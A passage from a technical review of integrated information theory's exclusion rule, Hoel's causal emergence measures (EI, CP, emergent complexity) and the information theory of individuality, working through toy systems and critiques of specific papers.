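φs = 0.911 × log₂ (0.997 / 0.547) = 0.788.

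α is the complex because its score of 0.788 is higher than 0.005 and zero. Part of the increase comes from α's greater predictability, and part from no longer having to cut between A and B. A pair with almost no integration at the fine grain can become a macro unit with a high score, as long as its members have even less on their own.

### How noise changes the best grain

In the same month, *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2026) introduced a new formula for φs that can reverse this result. The paper argues that a perfectly deterministic system cannot make a difference to itself. For example, if a unit always copies its own state, an experimenter can switch it on and off and see what happens, but if she leaves it alone, it stays in one state and never has an alternative.

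They therefore require a system both to have alternatives and to favour one of them. They call the first property intrinsic differentiation and measure it on the effect side by −log₂ p(e|s), which is zero when the effect is certain. They call the second intrinsic specification, which is the quantity from the second step of the φs calculation. Under the new formula, φs cannot exceed either.

For a single unit that keeps its present state with probability p, where p is at least 0.5,

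φs = min {p log₂ 2p, −log₂ p}.

The first term is zero for a unit that behaves like a coin toss, and the second is zero for a perfectly predictable one. The highest possible score is 0.427, when p is 0.744. EI, by contrast, increases with determinism. The perfectly predictable two-state version of the example chain had the highest EI. If it were a single unit in IIT, its φs would be 1 under the older formula and zero under the new one.

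The new formula also affects α, which is almost certain to stay off. Its differentiation is −log₂ 0.997, or about 0.004, and its φs cannot exceed that value.

| Candidate | φs, older formula | φs, new formula |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B as two units | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| A and B merged into α | 0.788 | 0.004 |

The fine-grained pair now has a slightly higher φs. Mayner and colleagues varied the noise by replacing 0.05 with p, 0.06 with p + 0.01, and 0.95 with 1 − p. They found that α has the higher φs only if p is between 0.096 and 0.5. With less noise than that, α has too few alternatives and the two-unit description has the higher φs.

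The same calculation reverses the result of the four-unit example. With both macro units off, the probability that both stay off is about 0.986. The φs of that system is therefore at most −log₂ 0.986, or 0.02, which is below the 0.044 of the fine-grained pair {A, B}. In both examples, only the formula has changed, not the wiring or the present state.

Noise also affects the extent of a complex. Mayner and colleagues reanalysed a six-unit system that becomes more deterministic as a parameter, K, increases. All six units form one complex when K is above about 0.775. Below that value, the system breaks up into two-unit complexes. The new formula does not cause this breakup, because differentiation limits φs only when K is above about 2.8.

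Coarse grains may still have the highest φs in real brains. Mayner and colleagues expect macro units in brains to have extra sources of alternatives, because many arrangements of molecules can correspond to one macro state and outside conditions fluctuate from moment to moment. But the small examples alone are no longer enough evidence that φs usually peaks at a coarse grain.

### A search for the best time step in fly brains

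IIT makes a prediction about time that researchers can compare with data. People can tell events apart at a scale of tens of milliseconds, but not microseconds. If experience has the grain at which integrated information is highest, that peak should occur at a time step of milliseconds, with lower values at much shorter and much longer steps.

In *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, Leung and Tsuchiya (2022) looked for such a peak in 13 fruit flies, both awake and under anaesthesia. Fifteen electrodes across each fly's brain recorded the combined electrical activity of many neurons. The researchers labelled each signal "on" or "off" depending on whether it was above or below its median, and treated each pair of electrodes as a two-unit system. They used Φ, the system score from the previous version of IIT, rather than φs.

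They lengthened the time step exponentially from around a millisecond, using two methods. One kept the original readings but compared each with a progressively later one. The other averaged the readings over longer and longer intervals before comparing them. To check the methods, they simulated two noisy units that influence each other after a delay of ten time steps, and Φ peaked at ten steps with both methods. The peak remained when the delay varied randomly between nine and eleven steps, and when they added a third unit but left it out of the calculation.

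The flies showed no such peak. With longer time steps, Φ fell steadily under the first method and rose steadily under the second, in both awake and anaesthetised flies. However, Φ was lower under anaesthesia at all time steps, as IIT predicts.

Leung and Tsuchiya then divided the waking values by the values under anaesthesia. With the first method, this ratio was highest at about 5 milliseconds according to a fitted curve, although the plotted values seemed to peak between 8 and 16. With the second method, it was highest at the shortest time step. IIT predicts a peak in the score itself, not in the ratio between two conditions. Dividing by the anaesthetised values could cancel distortions that affect both conditions, but this explanation came after the fact and worked with only one method.

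The study is therefore weak evidence for a single best time step. It is also a weak test of exclusion, because it looked only at pairs of electrodes, without searching larger sets for a complex, and estimated the transition probabilities from recordings rather than from interventions. Leung and Tsuchiya suggest that real brains may work at several timescales, which could hide a peak that is easy to see in a simulation with one fixed delay.

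### Objections to exclusion

Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, makes two objections to IIT that are easy to confuse. The one he develops at length is about information rather than overlapping systems. It concerns what he calls "information exclusion", the idea that consciousness comes from ruling out alternatives. Tononi illustrates the idea by comparing a photodiode with a person, both facing a dark room. The photodiode rules out only light, while the person also rules out every other scene she could have seen. Cerullo does not find the idea intuitive and says Tononi gives no argument for it. His objection also bears on the new requirement for intrinsic differentiation.

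Cerullo also objects to the exclusion rule itself. He accepts that people have one experience at a time, but thinks Tononi goes too far in using this fact to rule out overlapping conscious systems. He considers the rule untestable because nobody could find out whether they were part of another conscious entity.

Some parts of IIT are testable in principle. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch points out in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?* that the theory predicts a brain area would lose its consciousness if a change pushed its Φ below that of its parts. Marshall and colleagues add that experience should change only when one of the complex's own units changes state. If a neuron fires slightly earlier but its macro unit stays on, the person should not notice anything.

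Such tests could support the claim that a maximum of φs coincides with consciousness, but they could not easily show that an overlapping set with a lower score has no experience. That set would share neurons with the complex, and therefore its means of reporting. On this point Cerullo's objection stands, and the case for exclusion depends on philosophical argument.

#### The United States and the tiny organism

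Cerullo also reports two arguments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The first is that IIT without the exclusion rule would imply that the United States is conscious, because its citizens interact and the country as a whole has some integrated information. Schwitzgebel suspects that Tononi added exclusion just to avoid conclusions like this.

Marshall and colleagues treat the same case as a strength, and say that exclusion can explain why brains are conscious and nations are not. This explanation works only if brains have higher φs than nations. They plausibly do, because φs is very sensitive to weak links between parts, and people exchange far less information with one another than the two halves of a brain do. But nobody can compute φs for a brain or a nation. The rule also implies that if a nation had a higher φs than any of its citizens' brains, the nation would be conscious and its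 citizens would not.

Complex behaviour would not keep the citizens conscious either. Cerullo reports that Aaronson and Tononi agreed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates can have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

In Schwitzgebel's other argument, a tiny organism becomes part of somebody's brain. If the brain and the organism together score slightly higher than the brain alone, the larger system becomes the complex and the brain alone stops being conscious. It seems absurd that such a small addition could end a person's consciousness.

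The larger system takes priority only if its score is higher, though Cerullo's version makes it sound as if it always does. In the example from *IIT 4.0*, adding C to A and B lowered φs, so C stayed outside the complex. A defender of IIT could add that even when the larger system does take priority, the person's experience need not end. The new complex includes nearly all the same neurons, so its experience might be nearly the same. That reply is fairly convincing for the organism, but it fails for the nation, whose experience would presumably be nothing like a citizen's.

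The exclusion rule also leaves a problem about sudden change. When one system overtakes another, their φs values are almost equal, but the amount of consciousness can still jump, because IIT uses φs only to select the complex. It measures the amount of consciousness by structure integrated information (Φ in version 4.0), which adds up the causes and effects of all the complex's subsets and the relations among them. Two systems with equal φs can have very different Φ values.

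The system of two AND-like units shows how a very small change in noise could abruptly change the amount and kind of experience. At the noise level where the best grain changes, the two descriptions have the same φs, but one has three subsets that could contribute to the total (A, B and the pair), while the other has only α. Supporters of IIT can accept such jumps, but they cannot avoid them by pointing out that φs changes smoothly.

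#### Dependence on surroundings

Mørch also questions whether consciousness in IIT is really intrinsic. IIT's supporters say an experience exists for itself and not for an outside observer. But under the exclusion rule, whether a system is conscious depends on the Φ values of other systems, some of which include units outside it. A brain could keep all its internal connections and still stop being a complex because of a new connection to something else. Mørch asks why the intrinsic nature of the causal relations inside a system should depend on whether the system has the highest Φ.

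A defender can reply that the score, φs, measures the causal power a system has over itself, while the comparison determines only whether this power belongs to a separate entity. This distinction makes the rule consistent, but it does not fully answer the question, because the comparison still determines whether there is any experience.

Mørch does not want to abolish exclusion. She considers whether IIT could help panpsychists, who believe that even very simple physical things may be conscious, explain how many small experiences combine into one. On one view she discusses, when a whole gains the highest Φ, its parts stop having experiences of their own because those experiences fuse into a larger one. The loss of the parts' separate consciousness then seems less strange, since their experiences merge rather than disappear.

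Mørch finds that IIT, as it stands, conflicts with the form of panpsychism she favours. That view holds that experience is the inner nature of all physical structure, whereas IIT ties experience to a single grain. She suggests changing either the exclusion rule or the way IIT selects a grain.

### Consciousness and individuality

All these objections concern consciousness. IIT's supporters allow more than one level when the question is whether a brain, a colony or a company is an individual in some other sense. Tononi and Boly distinguish intrinsic entities, which are complexes, from "extrinsic entities", which are highly integrated but do not have the highest score. They think apples, tables and planets are probably extrinsic entities. Extrinsic entities can overlap and occur at several levels, but Tononi and Boly say only intrinsic, conscious entities "genuinely exist".

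Marshall and colleagues make a similar distinction between grains. A grain is a local maximum if it scores higher than most finer and coarser grains but doesn't have the highest score overall. In the brain, such grains might correspond to proteins, synapses, neurons and groups of neurons. Marshall and colleagues think scientists need these levels to understand how the brain works, although only one grain matters for experience.

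In 2018, Marshall and colleagues gave local maxima a larger role, saying that any local maximum of Φ has a well-defined border and grain from its own perspective. They found stable local maxima in a model of the yeast cell cycle. In the 2026 version of the theory, local maxima remain a scientific tool but do not exist for themselves.

A biologist could therefore accept the exclusion rule for consciousness and still count both a cell and the animal that contains it as individuals. To rule out one of them, she would need a reason that does not depend on experience. The observation that every experience is definite does not provide one, because a cell can be a biological individual whether or not it is conscious. The argument against double counting might provide one, because it concerns causal power in general, but only if that power cannot be acceptably divided between the cell and the animal.

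## Dividing causal contributions among several scales

Hoel recalls in *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, that he, Albantakis and Tononi were working on IIT when they developed the theory of causal emergence in 2013. They were used to looking for one dominant scale in IIT, so they looked for one in causal emergence too. He now thinks they missed the obvious point that nothing in causal emergence requires an exclusion rule.

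In 2025 Hoel replaced the single best scale with a method that divides causal contributions among several scales. The original version, *Causal Emergence 2.0*, follows one path from the microscale to a macroscale. It appeared in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*. By then, Jansma and Hoel had extended the method to every possible grouping.

### Scoring scales by CP

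The new method scores each scale by CP (determinism minus degeneracy) instead of EI. Since EI = CP × log₂ n, this removes the factor log₂ n, which favours fine scales. Hoel argues that this factor hides how causation changes from one scale to the next, and that EI therefore misses some cases of causal emergence.

Hoel gives the example of a chain with eight states in two classes of four, where each state leads only to members of its own class. If each state leads to all four with equal probability, EI is 1 bit for both the full description and the description that records only the class. Under the 2013 theory, there is therefore no causal emergence, but CP rises from 1/3 for the full description to 1 for the class description. He then makes each state increasingly likely to stay where it is. The gain in CP shrinks, and it reaches zero when every state is certain to stay put, because there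 is no noise left for a macroscale to remove.

Hoel also uses this chain to answer the objection about unequal weights. Each class receives half of the interventions at both scales, so the weights match, but CP still rises.

However, the amount of information has not risen. Nor does it rise in the example chain with states 1 to 4, where both scales have 0.811 bits of mutual information if the microscale's weights are kept. Dividing by log₂ n gives 0.406 for the microscale and 0.811 for the macroscale, so the whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller number. Aaronson's point about information therefore still holds. CP measures how close a description's causal links come to being perfect for a description of its size. That is reasonable to measure, but saying that a macroscale can have higher CP is a weaker claim than Hoel's 2017 claim that a macroscale can carry more information than its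 microscale.

Hoel also allows a version of CP that adds the average sufficiency and necessity of a system's transitions and subtracts 1. In the example chain, this version gives 0.33 for the microscale, 0.52 after merging two of the interchangeable states and 1 after merging all three. The usual version gives 0.406, 0.579 and 1. The order of the scales is the same in both versions, but the size of each gain differs.

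### Gains along one path

The path version works as follows.

1. Calculate CP for every grouping and discard any grouping that does not reproduce the microscale's behaviour over time.
2. Choose the remaining grouping with the highest CP as the endpoint. If several tie, choose the one with the most states.
3. Find the longest path of coarser and coarser groupings from the microscale to the endpoint.
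4. Give each step on the path the change in CP since the step before.

The total gain along the path is the system's causal emergence. In the example chain, one such path is

(1)(2)(3)(4) → (1,2)(3)(4) → (1,2,3)(4).

CP is 0.406 at the microscale, rises by 0.174 at the first merger and by 0.421 at the second, and ends at 1. Causal emergence is the total rise, 0.594, and the remaining 0.406 is the microscale's contribution.

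Hoel's first worked example has eight states, four of which have identical rows in the transition matrix. CP is 0.66 at the microscale and rises as he merges those four states. It reaches 1 when all four form one group, and further merging does not increase it.

To describe how the gains are spread along a path, Hoel defines emergent complexity. He divides each gain by the total gain to get a share, pᵢ, and takes the entropy of the shares:

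emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is zero if one step has the entire gain, and log₂ L if L steps have equal gains. The calculation does not include the microscale's own CP. In the example chain, the two shares are 0.29 and 0.71, which gives 0.87 bits out of a maximum of 1.

Hoel compares two eight-state systems. The first has two classes of four interchangeable states, and its CP rises from 0.14 at the microscale to 0.41 at the two-state description. The last merger adds 0.18 of this. He calls such a system "top-heavy" because most of the gain comes at the coarse end. In the second system, one state in each class behaves differently from the others, and the largest gain comes earlier on the path. The top-heavy system has an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits. The other has 2.07 bits in the preprint but 2.56 in the journal version. The journal figure is close to the maximum of 2.585 bits,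 which would require six equal gains, since a path from eight states to two has at most six steps.

Emergent complexity depends only on each scale's share of the total gain, so it can be high even when that total is small. The second system has a total gain of only 0.13, about half that of the top-heavy one.

The path version also doesn't determine which path to use. The example chain has three equally long paths, which begin by merging states 1 and 2, states 1 and 3, or states 2 and 3. The gains are the same on each, but an analyst who follows one path assigns no causal contribution to the groupings on the others. Hoel names this as a limitation and leaves the problem of combining paths to later work.

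### Contributions over the whole lattice

Jansma and Hoel solve that problem by comparing each scale with everything beneath it in the lattice. A scale is beneath another if merging some of its groups produces the other. The rule is

contribution = CP of the scale − highest CP of any scale beneath it.

The microscale has no scale beneath it, so its contribution is its own CP. Jansma and Hoel keep only the scales with a positive contribution and call them the emergent hierarchy. The example chain gives these results.

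| Grouping | Groupings of this kind | CP | Highest CP beneath | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1)(2)(3)(4) | 1 | 0.406 | – | 0.406 |
| (1,2)(3)(4) | 3 | 0.579 | 0.406 | 0.174 each |
| (1,2,3)(4) | 1 | 1 | 0.579 | 0.421 |
| (1,2)(3,4) | 3 | 0.082 | 0.579 | none |
| (1)(2)(3,4) | 3 | 0.046 | 0.406 | none |
| (1)(2,3,4) | 3 | 0.011 | 0.579 | none |
| (1,2,3,4) | 1 | – | 1 | none |

Five scales contribute, whereas the search for maximum EI kept only (1,2,3)(4). The microscale contributes almost as much as the top scale. The nine groupings that merge state 4 with one or two of the other states do not contribute, and neither does the grouping that merges all four states.

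The order of the largest contributors depends on the weights. If the coarser scales keep the microscale's weights instead of setting each group equally often, the contributions of the three kinds of scale are 0.406, 0.106 and 0.299, and the microscale contributes most. Jansma and Hoel are right that the existence of causal emergence no longer depends on equal weights, but the shape of the hierarchy can still depend on the weights chosen.

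Two small examples from the paper show how the rule separates useful groupings from useless ones. The first system has six states and a CP of 0.63 at the microscale. Grouping the states into three pairs raises the CP to 0.84, while a different set of three groups lowers it to 0.13. The second system has five states: a starting state, two that form a cycle, and two in which the system ends up. Of its 52 possible groupings, five contribute, including the microscale. The grouping that separates start, cycle and end contributes the most, and a person would probably describe the system the same way.

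### Rival groupings and double counting

The contributions in the table add up to about 1.35, although CP cannot exceed 1. Three groupings each get 0.174 for merging two of the interchangeable states. None of the three is below another, so the rule does not compare them, and each gets full credit for removing mostly the same noise. Jansma and Hoel describe the contributions as unique and non-redundant, but this is true only relative to the scales below each one.

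They acknowledge that the contributions generally do not sum to 1, and say that in practice the sum reflects the total possible CP. That second claim fails badly in larger systems with interchangeable states. In Hoel's eight-state chain from 2013, seven states lead at random to one another and the eighth leads to itself. Any merger among the seven raises CP, so every grouping that leaves the eighth state alone contributes. These make up 877 of the 4,140 possible groupings, and their contributions sum to about 67.

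Jansma and Hoel chart the average contribution at each level of the lattice, where a level includes all the groupings with the same number of groups. The averages for this chain add up to 1, so the charts still give a sensible picture of where CP rises. The number of contributing scales is much less meaningful, because all 877 groupings reflect the single fact that seven states are interchangeable. A count like this is not a good answer to the question of how many levels of a company matter.

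One remedy is to average over paths. In the example chain, each of the three rival groupings lies on one of the three paths to (1,2,3)(4), so each would get a third of 0.174, and the total would be 1. This resembles the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each player adds over every order in which players could join. Jansma and Hoel mention Shapley values as a possible future method.

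They also mention Möbius inversion, which would define a scale's contribution as its CP minus the contributions of all the scales beneath it. The three rivals would keep 0.174 each, but (1,2,3)(4) would get only 0.073, because the rule would subtract the contributions of all three and of the microscale. The contributions up to that scale would again add up to 1, but useless groupings such as (1)(2)(3,4) would have negative contributions. The two remedies give the top scale 0.421 and 0.073, so the division of credit depends heavily on the choice of rule.

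#### Starting from the bottom

In his essay, Hoel compares the method to dividing a pie fairly, but the method always credits the finest scale first and gives each coarser scale only what it adds. If the analyst started with (1,2,3)(4) and credited finer scales only with their improvement on coarser ones, the top scale would get 1 and every scale below it would get nothing. There are reasons to start with the finest scale, since an analyst can calculate a coarse description from a fine one but not the reverse. Still, the microscale keeps its full CP because of the order of comparison, so this result is not evidence against the view that the best scale excludes the rest.

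A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective commented that it was hard to see how Hoel deduces irreducibility from these scores. In this method, a scale's contribution is irreducible if every scale beneath it has a lower CP. Hoel says explicitly that the macroscales themselves are reducible, and an irreducible contribution does not imply that anything about the scale is missing from the microscale.

The order of comparison also affects Hoel's example of the computer. If the circuits were free of noise and no two of their states led to the same next state, the microscale would have a CP of 1. The machine code and operating system would then contribute nothing, even if they were useful to a programmer. In real circuits, many states do lead to the same next state, so coarser descriptions could still contribute. But neither Hoel nor Jansma and Hoel calculate the contributions for a real computer, so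 the example remains an analogy.

### Top-heavy, bottom-heavy and single-scale systems

Jansma and Hoel classify systems by how the causal contributions are distributed across scales. A system is top-heavy if the coarse scales contribute most, and bottom-heavy if the contributions are concentrated near the microscale. In other systems, the contributions peak at intermediate scales. They illustrate these patterns with five systems of eight states, small enough to check all 4,140 ways of grouping the states. The system with two classes of interchangeable states is top-heavy, and so is one with three starting states, three states that form a cycle, and two end states that alternate.

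To compare such shapes, they extend emergent complexity to the whole lattice by combining two quantities. One is the average entropy of the contributions along paths from bottom to top, which is high when many levels contribute equally. The other is high when scales at the same level contribute unequally. The two top-heavy systems have similar entropy along their paths, but contributions vary more within each level in the one with starting states, a cycle and end states, so it counts as more complex. The example chain has three scales at the same level that contribute equally, so this measure rates it as less complex than it would if their contributions differed.

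#### Networks grown by preferential attachment

Jansma and Hoel then tested whether the way a system grows affects its shape. They grew 40-node networks by adding one node at a time, each with one connection. A parameter, α, controlled how strongly new connections favored nodes that already had many. They treated each node as a state and each connection as a possible transition, and made all transitions out of a node equally likely.

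The networks were bottom-heavy when α was below 1 and top-heavy when it was well above 1, where a few nodes attracted most of the connections. The shift occurred between 1 and 1.5. Emergent complexity peaked near α = 1, where this growth rule produces a scale-free network, in which a few nodes have very many connections and the distribution of connections looks similar at different sizes. Jansma and Hoel call a system with high emergent complexity literally scale-free because no one scale dominates it. They conclude that this property overlaps with the network property but is not identical to it.

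This is the most interesting result in the paper, but the evidence for it is limited to five networks for each value of α. Forty states have roughly 10³⁵ possible groupings, too many to check, so Jansma and Hoel used a search that starts from the microscale, picks a few of the best mergers, and from each one keeps making whichever merger gives the highest CP. They then compared each scale only with the scales the search had visited. If the search missed a better scale beneath a given one, the calculated contribution of the upper scale is too high. The search could also miss contributing scales. They do not report how closely the search's results match those of a full search on systems small enough for both.

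Hoel has proposed a shortcut that requires no search. He takes the singular values of the transition matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix preserves independent differences between its inputs, discards the largest, and counts how many of the remaining values exceed their average. The top-heavy system with two classes has one such value, which exceeds the average by 0.61. The other system in his comparison has three, which exceed it by 0.489, 0.06 and 0.06.

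In the example chain, the shortcut finds a single value, 2/3 above the average. This equals the total gain in CP under the version that uses sufficiency and necessity. But a single value suggests one important macroscale, whereas the lattice method assigns contributions to four. The shortcut arguably gives the better answer here, because it does not count the three rival groupings separately.

#### Systems built for one emergent scale

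Jansma and Hoel also designed systems with only one emergent scale, built from cycles in which the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8. Merging part of a cycle does not make it more predictable, but merging the whole cycle gives one state that always leads to itself. The number of cycles therefore sets the number of states at the emergent scale. Even their small examples had 877 possible groupings of states, but only one macroscale made a causal contribution.

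Two cycles of four states illustrate the effect. The full description has a CP of 0.76. Merging just one cycle lowers this to 0.75, while merging both raises it to 1. The two-state description therefore contributes 0.24, and the intermediate scales contribute nothing.

The design of such a system removes the intermediate scales, but the microscale still contributes 0.76 under Jansma and Hoel's rule, about three times as much as the macroscale. This conflicts with their statement that the system's workings are "driven by just one lone macroscale and no others".

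They hope engineers could eventually design brain implants to work at the scales that matter for human psychology, and argue that human autonomy requires the psychological scale to contribute to the workings of brain and body. Designing such implants would be a large step from analyzing chains with a few states and known probabilities, because an engineer would first need a reliable transition matrix for a brain and some way to search the groupings of its states.

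### Macroscales that misdescribe the dynamics

The path version includes a check that Jansma and Hoel later dropped. Hoel starts the system in each possible state and follows the probabilities for five steps at both the microscale and the macroscale. If the results differ at all, he discards the macroscale. He does not treat passing as proof of a causal contribution, because a grouping can reproduce the dynamics exactly and still have no higher CP than the microscale.

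Jansma and Hoel say they left out the check because it made no significant difference to their results, but they do not show the data. The check makes a large difference for the machine with two working modes and an "off" state, described earlier. The three-state description has a CP of 0.465. Merging the two modes raises this to 0.758, so without the check the merged description contributes 0.293. With the check, the merged description contributes nothing, because it slightly overstates the probability that a working machine will be off after two steps. No other grouping raises CP, so the machine has causal emergence only if the check is left out.

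Dropping the check also weakens Jansma and Hoel's claim that criticisms such as those in *Causal Emergence* no longer apply. The new method still averages over states that behave differently, which Eberhardt and Lee objected to. A strict check removes many of these ambiguous groups of states, but the lattice version can assign them causal contributions.

Researchers who wanted to apply the method to real data could not restore the check in its old form. Transition probabilities estimated from recordings contain errors, so two states that behave identically will almost never have identical rows, and a rule that rejects every discrepancy would reject nearly every macroscale. Researchers would need to decide how much error to allow. They would also need to choose the smallest gain that counts as a contribution, which Jansma and Hoel leave as an adjustable threshold, because small estimation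 errors could push the gains of many useless groupings just above zero. Either choice could change the set of contributing scales.

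## Scoring candidate individuals by self-prediction

Unlike causal emergence, the information theory of individuality can score a team and each of its members as separate candidates. In their 2020 journal article, Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. They avoid definitions based on cell walls or reproduction, because in many ant species most workers never reproduce, and a virus cannot copy itself without a host cell. Everything outside a candidate's boundary counts as its environment.

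### Shared, unique and synergistic information

Let S be the system's present state, E the environment's present state and S′ the system's next state. A person who knows both S and E has I(S′; S, E) bits of information about S′. If the system and its environment are correlated, the person could get some of these bits from either one, and it is unclear which deserves the credit. Krakauer and colleagues therefore use partial information decomposition, a method that splits the total into four parts:

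- shared information, which is available from either S or E
- information unique to S
- information unique to E
- synergistic information, which is available only to someone who knows both.

They combine these parts into three scores, one for each form of individuality.

- Organismal: A* = I(S′; S) = shared + unique to the system.
- Colonial: A = I(S′; S | E) = synergistic + unique to the system.
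- Environment-determined: nC = I(S′; E | S) = synergistic + unique to the environment.

Here I(S′; S | E) is the information that S adds about S′ when E is already known. The organismal score is high for a system that has a memory of its own and carries information about its environment, as a well-adapted animal does. The colonial score is meant for collections such as microbes, which share little information with their environment but regulate themselves by constantly interacting with it. The environment-determined score is high for patterns that the environment imposes, such as vortices in a fluid with a temperature gradient. If nC is zero, the environment adds nothing to a prediction from the system's own state, and Krakauer and colleagues call the system informationally closed.

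Four simple systems show the differences. Each has one on-off unit, S, and an environment with one on-off unit, E. S and E together completely determine the next state, and they are independent coin tosses in every row except the second.

| How the system gets its next state | Type of information | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its present state | Unique to the system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
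| It keeps its present state, which always matches the environment | Shared | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It copies the environment | Unique to the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| It is on next if exactly one of S and E is on now | Synergistic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers disagree about how to calculate the four parts in general. The three scores do not depend on this dispute, because each is an ordinary mutual information that a researcher can calculate directly.

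Krakauer and colleagues also simulated a noisy version of this setup and varied how strongly the system's next state depended on its own past, on the environment, and on the two in combination. In a random environment with no combined effect, the organismal and colonial scores were indistinguishable. As the combined effect grew, the colonial score became highest where the separate effects were weak, and the organismal score stayed high only where the system depended strongly on its own past. When the environment's state also depended on its own past, a system that followed the environment closely had a high organismal score and low scores on the other two measures.

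That last result is awkward because a weathervane in a slowly changing wind would also get a high organismal score, since its present direction predicts its next one. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, describes a similar problem in which cells move together only because they are swimming toward the same patch of food, and a researcher might mistake them for one multicellular organism. He suggests measuring prediction quality separately for each state of the environment. The colonial score makes a similar correction, but it also removes credit for information that a well-adapted organism does carry, as in the second row of the table.

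The difference A* − A equals shared minus synergistic information. In *Community First Theory*, Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026) estimated this difference for 105 single-celled *Tetrahymena* swimming in tiny chambers. They used each cell's kinetic energy as its state and the average of the other cells as its environment. Early in the cell cycle, 97% of the cells were correlated with their neighbours and had a clearly positive difference. That share fell to 38% in the middle of the cycle and rose to 75% before the next division. In the middle phase, another 27% were correlated with their neighbours but had a difference close to zero.

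Ikegami and colleagues call this last group "information-closed" and interpret the state as a temporary form of autonomy. The label does not fit the definition of closure above. If A* − A is zero, then nC equals I(S′; E), so whenever the neighbours' movements help to predict the cell's next state, they add information that the cell's own past does not provide. The recordings better support the simpler claim that a cell's relation to its surroundings can change within one life cycle, so a score describes a candidate during a particular period.

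### Nested individuals and a score to maximize

Krakauer and colleagues say that individuality "can be nested". They want to keep every boundary that meets their criteria and then see whether familiar categories such as organelles, cells and populations are among them. But they also say researchers can identify organisms "by maximizing this measure". They never say whether accepting one boundary rules out others inside or around it.

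Bourrat points out that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, and that the theory ranks the resulting systems only by how accurately each predicts its own future. A ranking does not determine how many candidates to accept as individuals. Someone could rank a company's teams and departments this way and then accept the top one, the top ten or everything above some minimum.

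*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter version of the rule. It summarizes the theory as saying that an individual predicts its own future better than any of its parts, and that any addition makes its prediction worse. Taken literally, this definition rules out nesting. If a team and the company that contains it were both individuals, the company would have to score higher than the team, because the team is one of its parts, and also lower, because the rest of the company is an addition to the team.

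The raw organismal score cannot satisfy this definition anyway, because no addition ever lowers it. Suppose that the researcher moves the boundary to include another part, T. The score becomes

I(S′, T′; S, T) = I(S′; S) + I(T′; S | S′) + I(S′, T′; T | S).

The last two terms are mutual informations, which are never negative, so the score cannot fall. If a researcher adds the office clock to a team of AI agents, the team's score rises by however much the clock's past predicts its future, even though the clock has nothing to do with the team's work. Adding to a candidate individual cannot lower its colonial score either.

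Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, but they do not propose one. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, also notes that without some constraint the whole system would trivially be one individual. The problem extends beyond this theory, since *Flickering Emergences* states that almost all information-theoretic approaches to emergence start from the mutual information between a system's past and future.

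Bourrat would also take into account how much measurement and computation a description requires. His example is a simulation limited to 100 operations, where updating one entity takes one operation. With ten entities, the simulation can run for ten time steps, but if the researcher groups them into two collectives, it can run for 50. This is a good reason to use a coarser grain, but it does not show where to draw the outer boundary. A penalty for size would discourage adding the clock, but a penalty for computation might not, because a huge system with a simple enough description could require little computation.

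Krakauer and colleagues also suggest a more promising test in their 2020 paper, where they say that an expansion probably captures more of the individual if the individuality score rises and environmental determination falls. The clock fails this test because adding it leaves nC unchanged.

### Four units in two pairs

An example with four on-off units, A, B, C and D, shows how much depends on the rule for comparing candidates. The units start in random states. At each step, A and B copy each other's state, and so do C and D, but the two pairs are not connected.

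A alone scores zero, because its next state is B's present state, which A's own state does not predict. A and B together determine both of their next states, so the pair scores 2 bits. The whole system scores 4 bits. A researcher could also compare candidates by their score per unit, or by their excess over the parts, which is the candidate's score minus the sum of its parts' scores.

| Candidate | Raw score | Score per unit | Excess over single units | Excess at the weakest cut | nC |
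|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| {A, B} or {C, D} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One unit from each pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Three units | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All four units | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The raw score is highest for the whole system, even though it consists of two unrelated pairs. Dividing by size produces a tie between the pairs and the whole. The excess over the parts is highest for the pairs only if the researcher uses the weakest cut, the division that leaves the smallest excess. For the whole, that cut runs between the pairs, and the excess is 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If the researcher instead compares the whole with four separate units, the excess is 4 bits and the whole again scores highest. In integrated information theory, φs also depends on the weakest cut, although researchers calculate it from interventions.

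The test that combines A* and nC also stops at the pairs. Expanding from A to {A, B} raises the organismal score from 0 to 2 bits and lowers nC from 1 to 0. Expanding further to all four units raises the organismal score again, but nC cannot fall below 0.

All these values depend on the random starting states. Suppose a researcher watches only one run, in which A starts off and B starts on. The two units swap states at every step, so A's state alternates and is easy to predict from its own past. Over this run, A alone scores 1 bit, and so does the pair. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) criticizes the theory for this dependence on the observed states and proposes a version based on EI. Setting all 16 joint states equally often would give the raw scores in the table, whichever run the researcher had watched. But the whole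 would still score highest, so intervention alone does not solve the problem of size.

#### A link between the pairs

A small change to the wiring can produce nested individuals. Suppose D still copies C when A is off, but takes the opposite of C's state when A is on. The excess at the weakest cut is then 2 bits for {A, B}, 1 bit for {C, D} and 1 bit for the whole system. A researcher who accepts only the highest score keeps {A, B}, while accepting every positive score also keeps {C, D} and the whole system that contains both pairs, which is the kind of nesting that Krakauer and colleagues want.

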